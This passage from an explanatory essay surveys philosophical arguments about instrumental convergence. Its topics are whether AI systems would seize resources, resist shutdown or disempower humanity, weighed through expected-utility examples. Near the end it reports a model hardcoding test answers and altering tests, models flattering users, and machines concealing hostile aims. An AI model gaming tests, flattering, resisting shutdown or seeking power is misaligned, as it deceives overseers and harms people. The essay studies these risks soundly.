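Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that a powerful machine would not leave us alone merely because there is much more energy elsewhere, since it could take the Earth's energy as well. Anyone who claims it would leave the Earth alone has to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields, and every square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. Similarly, the agent in the model trades with people only while it gains more by trading than by taking what they have.

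The theorems are sound, but the model makes taking resources unusually easy. The agent can act in every region at once, so taking resources from one region never distracts it from another. It also values only the final state, so it does not mind delay. By contrast, Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery shop as soon as possible. Pausing to hoard resources would only delay the delivery. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent stands outside the environment it acts on, which makes it awkward to study self-preservation in the same model.

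More importantly, the main theorems apply to agents that care little or nothing about some region. A paperclip maximiser seems to be such an agent, since it values a forest only as material for paperclips. Whether most possible goals would make an agent similarly indifferent depends on how we count goals.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow counts in a way that lets an agent care about anything at all. The method has four steps:

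1. List the possible worlds, meaning all the complete ways things might turn out. The list is finite.
2. Give each world a random number for how much the agent wants it. Every world has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it, and gets its number independently of the others.
3. Calculate the expected utility of each act the agent could perform.
4. Find the probability that a particular act has the highest expected utility.

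Each world includes a record of what the agent did, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. Gallow thinks this is the right way to treat real decisions. If a machine wants to calculate digits of pi, we should not rule out in advance that it would rather keep calculating than stop to turn people into computers.

An act is a convergent means, in a weak sense, if an agent with random desires choosing among n acts is more likely than 1/n to choose it. When there are only two acts, neither can pass this test, because the difference between their expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds for every one-off decision between two acts, including a choice between shutting down and seizing a power station. With more than two acts, the probabilities can differ, but none can fall below 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts, for example, each has at least a 25% chance of being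 the best.

Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is certain to produce a particular world, while each of two others could produce any of four worlds with equal probability. If we draw the value of each world independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected utility of the certain act also has a standard deviation of 1. The expected utility of each of the others is an average of four values, so its standard deviation is only 1/2. Because its expected utility varies more, the certain act is the best of the three about 40% of the time, against about 30% for each of the others, and it is also the most likely to be the worst.

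This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own thinking may not know what it will choose afterwards, so the improvement could leave more to chance. Even staying alive might leave more to chance than dying, if the agent is likely to disrupt everything around it.

The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b. If it keeps its present desires, it will pick whichever it now prefers. If it changes them, it will pick a. So it must compare the world in which it changes its desires and gets a with the better of two worlds in which it keeps them. If we draw all three values from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best world is one in which it keeps its desires. Gallow expects a similar bias in many other decisions, though not all.

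The third is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are 100 prizes and the agent's desires are random, the first prize is the one it most wants with probability 1%, so it will wait on the first day with probability 99%. The probability is the same whether the agent commits to a whole plan at the start or works out what it will want on each later day and decides accordingly.

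Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. The third bias doesn't always favour survival, even though a dead agent makes no choices. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. In each round, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose there are at most ten rounds. The agent can plan to take the safe option in any one of them, or never, which makes 11 plans, and 10 of the 11 begin with pulling the trigger. If it is equally likely to adopt any of the 11, it will probably pull the trigger at least once, although an agent that never takes the safe option has only about a 16% chance of surviving all ten rounds.

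The example shows that the option that keeps a machine alive isn't always the one that leaves it more choices. But in the example the safe option ends all further choices, and usually death does that. Suppose one act switches a machine off for good and the other leaves it running with three things it could do. Gallow's method then gives a probability of 3/4 that staying on is best, the same as in the two-door calculation. So Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues less about the mathematics than about how often real decisions have this structure. For instance, Gallow doubts that killing everyone would leave a machine with more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

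### What Gallow's examples leave out

None of the decisions Gallow analyzes includes an act such as building better tools now to do more with them later. Some critics think this omission undermines the conclusion, because the convergence thesis is about such acts.

Gallow answers that the result about pairs of acts holds for every decision, however complicated. It also holds for whole plans, if the agent can commit itself to one at the start. If we compare any plan that begins with building tools with any plan that does not, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other.

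That is true, but it doesn't settle whether technology is a convergent means. Suppose there are ten complete plans and nine of them begin with building a tool. Even if each plan is equally likely to be the best, and any two are evenly matched, 90% of random goals would call for building the tool. Gallow's third bias allows for this. To decide whether technology is a convergent means, we should compare all the plans that begin with it against all the plans that don't.

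However, a tool can be useful without increasing the number of plans, because the outcomes it makes possible can differ more from one another. Suppose a robot can end up one, two or three metres down the road without a bicycle, and 10, 20 or 30 kilometres away with one. If we draw a value for each of the six places independently, the robot needs the bicycle to reach the best place only half the time. But under most goals that anyone can think of, places a metre apart would be almost equally valuable. If the three nearby places had exactly the same value, they would count as one outcome, and the robot would need the bicycle with probability 3/4.

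Gallow's method cannot capture this advantage, because it makes the value of each world independent of the value of every other, however similar they are. Real goals probably don't work this way, since a goal compact enough for a machine to store will usually treat many similar worlds alike. The independence assumption may therefore be a large part of the reason Gallow finds no bias towards technology. However, random desires also slightly favour acts that leave less to chance, which counts against new technology because its results are hard to predict. Gallow's results do not show which effect would be larger in a real decision.

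Without the independence assumption, we have to say which worlds are similar. That is fairly easy for a goal such as making paperclips. Two worlds are similar if they contain about the same number of paperclips, and a world with better factories is likely to contain more. For a goal that nobody could put into words, we have no idea which worlds the agent would treat as similar, so we cannot do the calculation.

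### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much depends on the way we divide up the outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave. It only carries out some harmless internal process there, such as counting sheep.

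If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, once we relabel the states. The theorem that implied most goals favour avoiding shutdown then implies that most favour entering Dreamland. If the agent could remain in any of 100 states, 97 of them in Dreamland, and each had a different reward, then 97% of the ways to rearrange those rewards would put the highest one in Dreamland. In those cases, an agent that maximised its long-run average reward would go there and stay.

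Thorstad sees two ways for Turner and colleagues to respond. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could easily remove the danger by providing a Dreamland and teaching machines about it. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks that making it means giving up the counting argument. If an agent would treat a vast network of harmless states much as it treats a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it would avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

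The first response is hard to believe. A paperclip maximiser would have no interest in Dreamland, however many states it had, because none of them would contain any paperclips. The second seems right, and accepting it may weaken Turner and colleagues' argument less than Thorstad thinks. They could still count outcomes if they counted only differences that an agent's goal is likely to depend on. For a paperclip maximiser, these would include whether it runs a factory, which affects the number of paperclips, but not the order in which it counts sheep.

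The case for avoiding shutdown would then rest on the claim that most of the goals a machine might have concern the outside world, which a running machine can affect and a machine in Dreamland cannot. That is plausible for paperclips, cakes and most other goals people have imagined. But the theorem does not support the claim, because it treats every rearrangement of the rewards equally and so gives goals about the outside world no more weight than an alien goal about the order of the sheep.

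### Rearranged rewards and the agent we actually have

Thorstad's other main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to divide up the outcomes. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3, gives no other state more than 2, and cares only about the long run will shut itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements are relevant to its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

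Thorstad illustrates this with a choice about an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of these numbers, or 75%, a crime has the highest value. The arithmetic is the same as for the two doors. But this does not mean that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, or that listing more crimes would raise that chance, because his genes and upbringing did not assign his values at random.

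Training does not pick a machine's values at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that treating all reward functions as equally likely makes sense only when we know nothing about which one the machine will have. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that gives the machine no incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

Thorstad is more optimistic. He argues that a superintelligent machine would need only imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. But a machine could reach that conclusion without caring about it, like Dung's professor of ethics. Thorstad's objection to the counting argument does not depend on this optimism, only on training making some goals far more likely than others.

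If training goes wrong, the machine will probably end up with a goal related to the intended one. A machine trained to make paperclips might come to value staples, pictures of paperclips, or a high number on the counter that records its output. It is much less likely to adopt a random rearrangement of its designers' preferences, in which it values an empty desert exactly as much as they wanted it to value a full warehouse. Each of the likelier mistakes would give the machine some use for electricity and a reason to stay on. We can tell this only because we have some idea of what the goal might be, and so can work out what making staples or tampering with a counter requires. The machine might still not act on these reasons if other considerations outweighed them.

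## Would a machine act on these reasons as a person would?

Money helps with almost anything a person might want, but few people rob banks, and even fewer try to rule the world. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A prediction of his behaviour based only on his uses for money would be wrong.

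Bostrom makes a similar prediction about machines in his convergence thesis. He claims that certain things would be useful to them, and infers that they are likely to pursue those things. Gallow and Thorstad both argue that this conclusion does not follow.

### From useful to worth pursuing

Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and he might well fail. People who say that a machine "will be incentivised" to acquire power tend not to distinguish between having power and trying to get it. They may mean that power would be useful to the machine if it had it, which is fairly easy to show. But to predict what the machine will do, they have to show that trying to get power is better than its other options.

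If power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, it is trivially useful to every agent. But Gallow points out that birthday candles would be useful in the same sense if they required no sacrifice, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard candles. If power instead means having more options, it can have drawbacks, because more options take longer to consider and other agents may resent whoever has power.

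Thorstad adds a further step. Most people pursue money to some extent, and he very much hopes that his employer will go on paying him every month. Far fewer pursue it at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. He therefore distinguishes three claims, which come to this in the case of power:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
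2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue so much of it that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. The argument does need machines that would go that far, but perhaps not a wide range of them, since one sufficiently capable machine could be enough.

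Bostrom himself gives examples of useful things that are not worth the resources they use. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. He also allows that an agent with no easy way to gather more resources may do better not to try, and that an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have left it nothing to take.

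Some people have told Gallow that getting resources or technology would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent machine than for us. He replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about the machine's desires. He is only partly right, because the machine's abilities matter too. Whether it would mind spending ten years on a project depends on its desires, but how long the project would take and whether it would succeed depend on its abilities.

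### A gamble on seizing resources

Suppose an agent values reaching its goal at 1 and missing it at 0. It has a 0.6 chance of reaching the goal with the resources it already has. If it seized more, its chance would rise to 0.9, but if it tried and failed, its chance would fall to 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability q is therefore worth 0.9q, which is more than 0.6 only if q is greater than 2/3.

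The agent may also care about the people it would harm. The table subtracts a fixed amount for that harm, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Loss the agent counts for harming others | Value of the attempt | Value of not trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

An agent that maximises expected utility will try in the second and fourth cases but not in the first and third. It follows the same rule in all four cases, and the resources are equally useful to it. We can't predict what it will do without knowing its chance of success and how much it cares about others.

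The last row is the most worrying because a concern for others that restrains the agent when it has an 80% chance of success no longer restrains it when success is certain. The agent would hold back whatever its chances only if it counted harming others as a loss greater than 0.3, the most it could gain. So the same moderate scruples that might keep a person of ordinary abilities behaving well all her life would not restrain a far more capable agent.

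How much the agent stands to gain matters too. Bostrom notes that even a machine that wants to make just 32 paperclips could acquire resources without limit to keep checking that it had made 32, if doing so had no relevant drawback. But each check would add very little. Suppose the machine is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, and that seizing a laboratory would let it become 99.99% sure. If a failed attempt would again leave it with nothing, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 99.91%, and even then the gain would be so small that a slight concern for the laboratory's owners would be enough to stop it.

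Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition therefore depends on resources becoming very easy to obtain. He imagines probes that copy themselves using whatever they find in space, so that one successful launch could eventually colonise much of the reachable universe. A machine might then collect distant resources even for a very small benefit at home. But taking resources from people who could resist would still be risky.

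### How people and software differ

Most people care about others for their own sake. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips has no such concern, so it does not count harm to people as a loss. Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank is a good reason to doubt that useful things are always worth pursuing, but it is little evidence of how a machine without the values that restrain him would act.

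Fear of punishment restrains even people who care little about others. Suppose a robber has an 80% chance of success, and prison would be as bad for her as reaching her goal would be good. Failure is then worth −1 instead of 0, so the attempt is worth 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, and she leaves the bank alone. A machine that cares only about its goal would not mind prison in itself. Once it had no chance of reaching the goal, no further punishment could make it worse off. However, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might suspect it was living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. It might then behave well in case it was being tested, but it might also guess that the test was of something else.

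Survival is usually one of a person's final goals, but software that can copy itself may care little about any one body, as Bostrom noted. If a hidden copy would still have a 0.4 chance of reaching the goal after a failed attempt, an attempt that succeeds half the time is worth 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. That is better than the 0.6 chance of reaching the goal peacefully, so a gamble that would be foolish for an agent with one body becomes worthwhile. But copies could also make the machine safer if it did nothing. If they raised its chance of reaching the goal peacefully to 0.85, even an attempt with an 80% chance of success would be a worse choice, since it would be worth 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

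Engineers may also be able to edit a machine's goals. People often accept changes to their own goals. In Bostrom's example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even if she doesn't much like children now. A machine that wants only paperclips would normally treat such a change as a threat. If it expected engineers to replace its goal before it had finished, doing nothing might give it only a 0.3 chance of success, so even an attempt worth 0.45 would be better. But the same access would let engineers make the machine care about people before it could take such a gamble.

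A machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do 40 years' worth of thinking in under five months. It could compare more plans and might finish carrying one out before anyone noticed, though physical processes such as concrete setting would take as long as before. If it did not age, it could also wait for better odds. An agent that does not try to take resources when its chance of success is 50% might try once the chance reached 80%, so its good behaviour before then would be poor evidence of its intentions.

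### The fear of being switched off

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spacecraft's crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. As the surviving astronaut removes its memory modules, HAL tells him it is afraid. An essay on the website Human Progress argues that people who expect machines to resist shutdown are projecting their own evolved motives onto them. Natural selection favoured creatures that stayed alive long enough to reproduce. Until recently, such creatures were the only goal-directed agents anyone knew, so it is easy to assume that a machine with goals would also try to survive.

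The essay grants, however, that the convergence argument requires "no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all". It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." This is true even if the robot has no fears, as with Omohundro's chess robot, so the charge of projection applies to HAL but not to Russell's robot.

Fear would be a poor guide to what Russell's robot would do. A frightened person may try to stay alive even when survival would serve none of her other goals. The robot would have no reason to resist shutdown once it had delivered the coffee, or if a second robot could deliver it equally well. But it might resist people who only wanted to change its goal to making tea, even if they posed no threat to its existence.

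The essay's better objection is that machines need not have the lasting, overarching goals that would give them a reason to survive. No chess program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate, because its "goal" is confined to one game or even one move. The essay recommends that designers write goals that apply only while the machine is running and are always subject to further instructions. They might add a rule that reduces the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

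Such a rule might work, but much depends on its wording. Suppose a coffee machine's reward is the number of cups it makes that day. It would normally make ten, but its owner tells it to shut down after four. If it obeys, it gets 4, and if it resists, the rule gives it 0, so it obeys. But if the order comes before the first cup, it gets 0 either way and has no reason to obey. If it can talk the owner out of giving the order, it gets 10, unless the rule counts persuasion as resistance. The designers also have to make sure the machine ends up with the goal they wrote, not just something close to it.

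The essay accepts that machines would probably acquire a robust drive to survive if they competed and reproduced without human supervision, much as domestic animals go feral when they escape from their breeders. Such a machine could resist shutdown because selection had favoured machines that did so, even if survival did not help it reach any other goal. Experiments would have to settle whether present AI systems are indifferent to shutdown, as the essay claims.

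### Does power-seeking follow from misaligned goals?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a careful version of the argument from power-seeking in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). As Thorstad restates it, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
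3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of six probabilities. If each were 80%, the conclusion would be about 26% likely.

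The fourth premise connects a machine's goals to its behaviour. Carlsmith reasons that we should expect a machine to seek power by default if it is planning in pursuit of a problematic objective, power would promote that objective, and the machine understands enough about the world to see this. He also says this is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. The word "promote" makes the difficulty easy to miss, because seizing resources would promote the agent's goal in every row of the table if it succeeded, yet in two rows the agent should not try.

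Carlsmith later distinguished machines with a clearly separate goal and planning system from "messier" ones, which act on a mix of impulses, habits and desires. A messier machine might never consider seizing power, much as most people never seriously consider robbing a bank. Even a highly intelligent machine could do its usual work brilliantly without acting on every instrumental reason it has.

Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerous. He describes two more serious kinds. In "catastrophic underweighting", a machine cares far too little about humanity being disempowered. In "rapid swamping", a machine may care about that harm, but it values some other goal so much that achievable amounts of that goal outweigh it.

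Either can reverse the decision in the table's third row, where the attempt is worth 0.52 and not trying is worth 0.60. If the machine counts the harm as 0.05 instead of 0.2, the attempt is worth 0.67 and it goes ahead. If it still counts the harm as 0.2 but values its goal at 10 instead of 1, the attempt is worth 7.2 − 0.2 = 7.0 and not trying is worth 6, so it also goes ahead. In the second case the machine cares about people as much as before, so an engineer who checked only whether it cared about people would not notice the problem.

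Russell gives an example of how such a machine might arise. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within weeks, it gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad replies that a superintelligent system would hardly need its goals stated so crudely, citing the moral understanding that language models already show. Such understanding makes the system less likely to misunderstand the request. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and Thorstad accepts that a system that wished to disempower humanity would have good reason not to tell us.

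### Does conflict lead to destruction?

A machine may have goals that conflict with ours without wanting to destroy us, and philosophers have recently debated how much this protects us. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne examine the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and, if they do, will destroy humanity. They consider a period of a few thousand years. By "destroy" they mean cause extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count cases where machines take over government but leave people largely free in their personal lives.

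Humans could survive if powerful machines had goals that gave them no reason to destroy us. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that we can rely on this. They argue that companies want AI workers that will help them succeed, often at the expense of other companies, so designers will build machines that favour some people over others. They also argue that whatever a machine's goals are, taking control of the Earth would help it achieve them.

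Svarc (2025) replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states also plan for the long term, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, but this alone does not show that a powerful enough state would destroy humanity. Anyone who claimed that it would should describe how, for instance by pointing to nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

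Svarc also objects that the convergence thesis doesn't specify how much power a machine would seek. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interests. According to Svarc, the argument needs a much stronger premise, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, a machine's best chance of achieving everything it wants is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. Like Thorstad's third claim, this premise requires the gain from pursuing power to outweigh everything else the machine cares about.

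In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathize with both points but note that states keep the peace partly by deterring each other, which requires somewhat comparable power. People might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful machine. In the table's terms, deterrence makes an attempt less likely to succeed or makes failure more painful, and neither does much to restrain a machine that is almost certain to succeed. They add that even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years, so the comparison is less reassuring than it seems.

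Some writers compare our position with that of the Indigenous peoples of the Americas when they met technologically superior Europeans. Human Progress objects that the Europeans were evolved creatures, so their conduct does not show what machines would want. The objection is fair, but the comparison still illustrates how little a weaker group can do to deter a stronger one that wants what the weaker group has.

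If people could not deter a machine, other machines might be able to. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a world with many superintelligent systems, some of which care about people. If the systems bargained, those that cared about people could secure a share of the resources for humanity. But the systems might fight instead, or the hostile ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even if friendly ones existed.

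Cappelen and colleagues break the risk that machines will destroy us into three probabilities: that a machine seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. With made-up values of 50%, 40% and 20%, the risk would be 4%. They do not claim that convergence proves machines will destroy us. They say it is enough for their purposes if this route makes successful alignment a few percentage points less likely. Svarc attacks a much stronger claim, and his objections do little to refute this one.

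The second step matters because people can influence it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine hostile conditions in which people constantly replace machines, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. A machine in those conditions would have little to lose. If it had only a 0.3 chance of reaching its goal peacefully, it would gamble on an attempt with a 50% chance of success. If people gave it enough help to raise its peaceful chance from 0.6 to 0.75, even an attempt with an 80% chance of success would no longer be worthwhile, because it would give the machine only a 0.72 chance of reaching its goal. A machine certain to win would be much harder to satisfy. Unless it cared about people, they would have to offer it at least a 0.9 chance, which is as much as it could get by force.

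## What do the AI systems built so far show about goals and means?

The paperclip maximiser and the coffee robot have whatever goals their inventors say they have, but real AI systems do not come with a goal that anyone can read off. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models, programs that produce text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in billions of human-written texts. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers people like or tasks it completes. At both stages, a procedure called gradient descent makes small adjustments to billions of numbers inside the model to make whatever worked more likely. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, so we have to work out from other evidence what goals, if any, the finished system has.

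### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce very strange goals. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare it with natural selection. Hiding nuts helps a squirrel survive the winter and breed, but the squirrel hides them just because it wants to. Evolution could find this instinct far more easily than a brain that understood winter. Similarly, a taste for sugar led our ancestors to nourishing food but now leads us to junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also tends to pick up whatever inner mechanism most easily improves the score, whether or not it is the one the developers wanted.

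The training data may also fail to distinguish between two goals. Suppose the most helpful answer to each of 1,000 training questions is also the one users like best. A model with the goal of helping and a model with the goal of winning approval will give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They will differ only later, for instance when a user asks for an opinion of a bad business plan. Yudkowsky and Soares think current models have ended up closer to seeking approval, because they flatter users, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions.

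*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* gives another example, a robot that has learned to paint a barn red. The robot may not care about red barns. It may have come to like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm or approving looks from its owner, and most likely it has a mixture of such preferences. If it became much more intelligent, it might find better ways to satisfy them than painting barns. Humans did something similar when they invented contraception. Evolution "trained" people to reproduce, yet few men are eager to donate sperm, although doing so could give them hundreds of children.

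The barn example shows that many goals are compatible with the same training, but not which of them are likely. The training is also compatible with a desire to paint barns red until 2040 and blue afterwards, and nobody expects training to produce that. The comparison with evolution is meant to give a reason to think that crude substitutes for the intended goal are likely. How good a reason it is depends on how closely training resembles evolution.

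### Learning from human text

Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" from text before anyone rewards it for being either, so training can attach a motive to a concept the model already has. Training may still fail to do this, since a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but the intended goal is easier to instil than a desire for genetic fitness was.

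Carlsmith adds that researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise. He grants that this evidence is selective, presumably because researchers are more likely to notice the ones they recognise. He is more impressed by how well fairly simple training has carried over to new situations. He thinks people who treat a model's strange behaviour in a new situation as a sign of alien goals should also count its good behaviour in new situations as evidence against such goals.

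In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text makes human-like goals more likely, but argue that this hardly helps. They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with someone correcting their spelling, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but have no realistic chance of producing either.

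The comparison assumes that the target is tiny. That may be right if the machine will reshape the whole future according to its goals, because a small mistake in what it valued could then ruin almost everything. Carlsmith accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that people need to build such a machine. He thinks they should aim for machines that follow instructions and reject any opportunity to seize power, and that a machine could do this reliably even if its motives were rather strange. Similarly, programs that recognise cats in photographs make some mistakes no human would but are still accurate enough to use.

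The kind of motive matters as well as its content. An agent whose goal is to tell as few lies as possible will lie today if that prevents it from telling five lies next week. An agent that simply refuses to lie will not. Carlsmith wants machines to treat instructions in the second way. Such a machine would let its owner switch it off, even though it could then follow no further instructions. An absolute refusal to seize power, unlike a modest concern for other people, would hold even when the machine was certain to succeed.

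Carlsmith sees difficulties with this. People will want some machines to pursue long-term results, such as making money, and a machine told to make as much as it can without breaking the law has a reason to look for harmful schemes that the law does not cover. The stranger its motives, the harder it is to predict what it will count as breaking a rule. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such refusals from machines more intelligent than we are.

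### Many values or a single goal?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is much less worried. He argues that language models have no goals of their own and take most of their values from human text. Living things have to maintain themselves, and natural selection has given them many partly independent ways of telling good from bad. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A language model does nothing to maintain itself, because data centre staff do that, and it gets its goals from its users. Developers also select models for usefulness, which Heylighen thinks makes them servile instead of domineering.

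The flattery of AI systems troubles Yudkowsky and Soares, who see it as a strange drive that nobody intended. Heylighen thinks we should expect it when developers reward a system for pleasing people. The two accounts are compatible, since nobody intended the flattery to go so far. But wanting to please is not a very alien goal, because it is common in people.

Heylighen also thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is..." will produce something like "wrong", because most authors would finish it that way. It learns their values together with their knowledge. He puts at zero the chance that a model asked to design a system that made as many paperclips as possible would suggest using human flesh, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes this a plausible next step.

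But the likely next words depend on the words before them. Human writing includes crime novels and propaganda, so a model that predicted text well would make a murderer in a novel talk like a murderer. Models also no longer merely predict text. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a model may predict that a dirty joke will probably end with a swear word, yet end it differently because its developers trained it not to swear. Reinforcement learning makes such a model more polite than the human writing it learned from. If developers rewarded something harmful by mistake, the same kind of training could make a model worse than that writing.

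Heylighen's other argument is meant to cover every intelligent agent. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are around 30⁶⁰ or 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent in the real world faces even more possibilities and has to ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen thinks living things manage this because their many values direct their attention to what matters. An agent that judged everything by one goal would, in his view, lack this guidance. It could not even begin to "eliminate all obstacles" to making paperclips, since those obstacles would include hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and every human being.

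Chess programs are a good reason to doubt this. They cannot examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, but they play superbly with no goal except winning. They do this by estimating how promising each position is. A program may give a high score to positions in which its king is safe, for example, but it will give up that safety for a forced win. So an agent needs many ways of judging what is relevant, but they can all serve a single final goal. A paperclip maker also doesn't have to remove every obstacle. A factory manager has a good reason to install a lightning conductor even if she has no plan for meteorites.

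Heylighen's view is better supported for the systems that exist now. The same model can give answers that seem to express different values depending on what someone asks it, which does not look much like a machine that judges everything by one measure. But having many goals does not make an agent safe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if a machine has many strange goals, at least one of them would probably benefit from building factories. If it had 20 independent goals, each with a 10% chance of being impossible to satisfy fully, the chance that at least one could never be fully satisfied would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Carlsmith replies that one such goal gives the machine a reason to seek power, but its other motives may outweigh it.

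### Writing code to pass the tests

Yudkowsky and Soares think we can already see alien drives when models are in unusual situations, and they list several cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* One concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Programmers usually test code by running it on a few examples. Anthropic reported that the model occasionally wrote code that returned the expected answers for these tests without solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the tests. Suppose someone asks for a program that squares any number, and the tests use 2, 3 and 10. A program that contains only the answers 4, 9 and 100 will pass, but it won't work for any other number.

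One user reported that the model apologised when he caught it doing this and then did it again. In an interview with *Persuasion*, Soares took this to mean that the model in some sense knows what its users want and does something else. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar lesson from models that encourage users' delusions but say, when asked, that doing so would be harmful. They allow that a model may somehow lose access to this knowledge during a long conversation. If it does not, the model is a real example of what was only hypothetical in earlier arguments, a system that understands what is right but is not motivated to do it.

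It is harder to say what the model's goal is instead. It might be to pass tests, which would be an odd thing to pursue for its own sake. Heylighen points out that people do similar things. Teachers drill their pupils for an exam instead of helping them understand the subject, and scientists publish several thin papers instead of one good one. But a teacher who does this usually wants to keep her job or help her pupils get into university. If the exam stopped counting, she would presumably stop drilling. A model that kept trying to pass tests when nothing depended on them would have an alien goal, though of the mildest kind.

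The model may also have no such goal. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) reviews research on how a reward can differ from what its designers want. The reward can give the right things the wrong weights, measure a substitute for the right thing, or measure the right thing over too narrow a range. A reward for passing a few test cases has the last of these faults, and a model trained on it may learn tricks that pass, much as the squirrel's ancestors acquired an instinct for hiding nuts. The guide *Why do AI systems misbehave*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists other possible influences on a model's behaviour, including its training data, the software around it and the earlier parts of the conversation.

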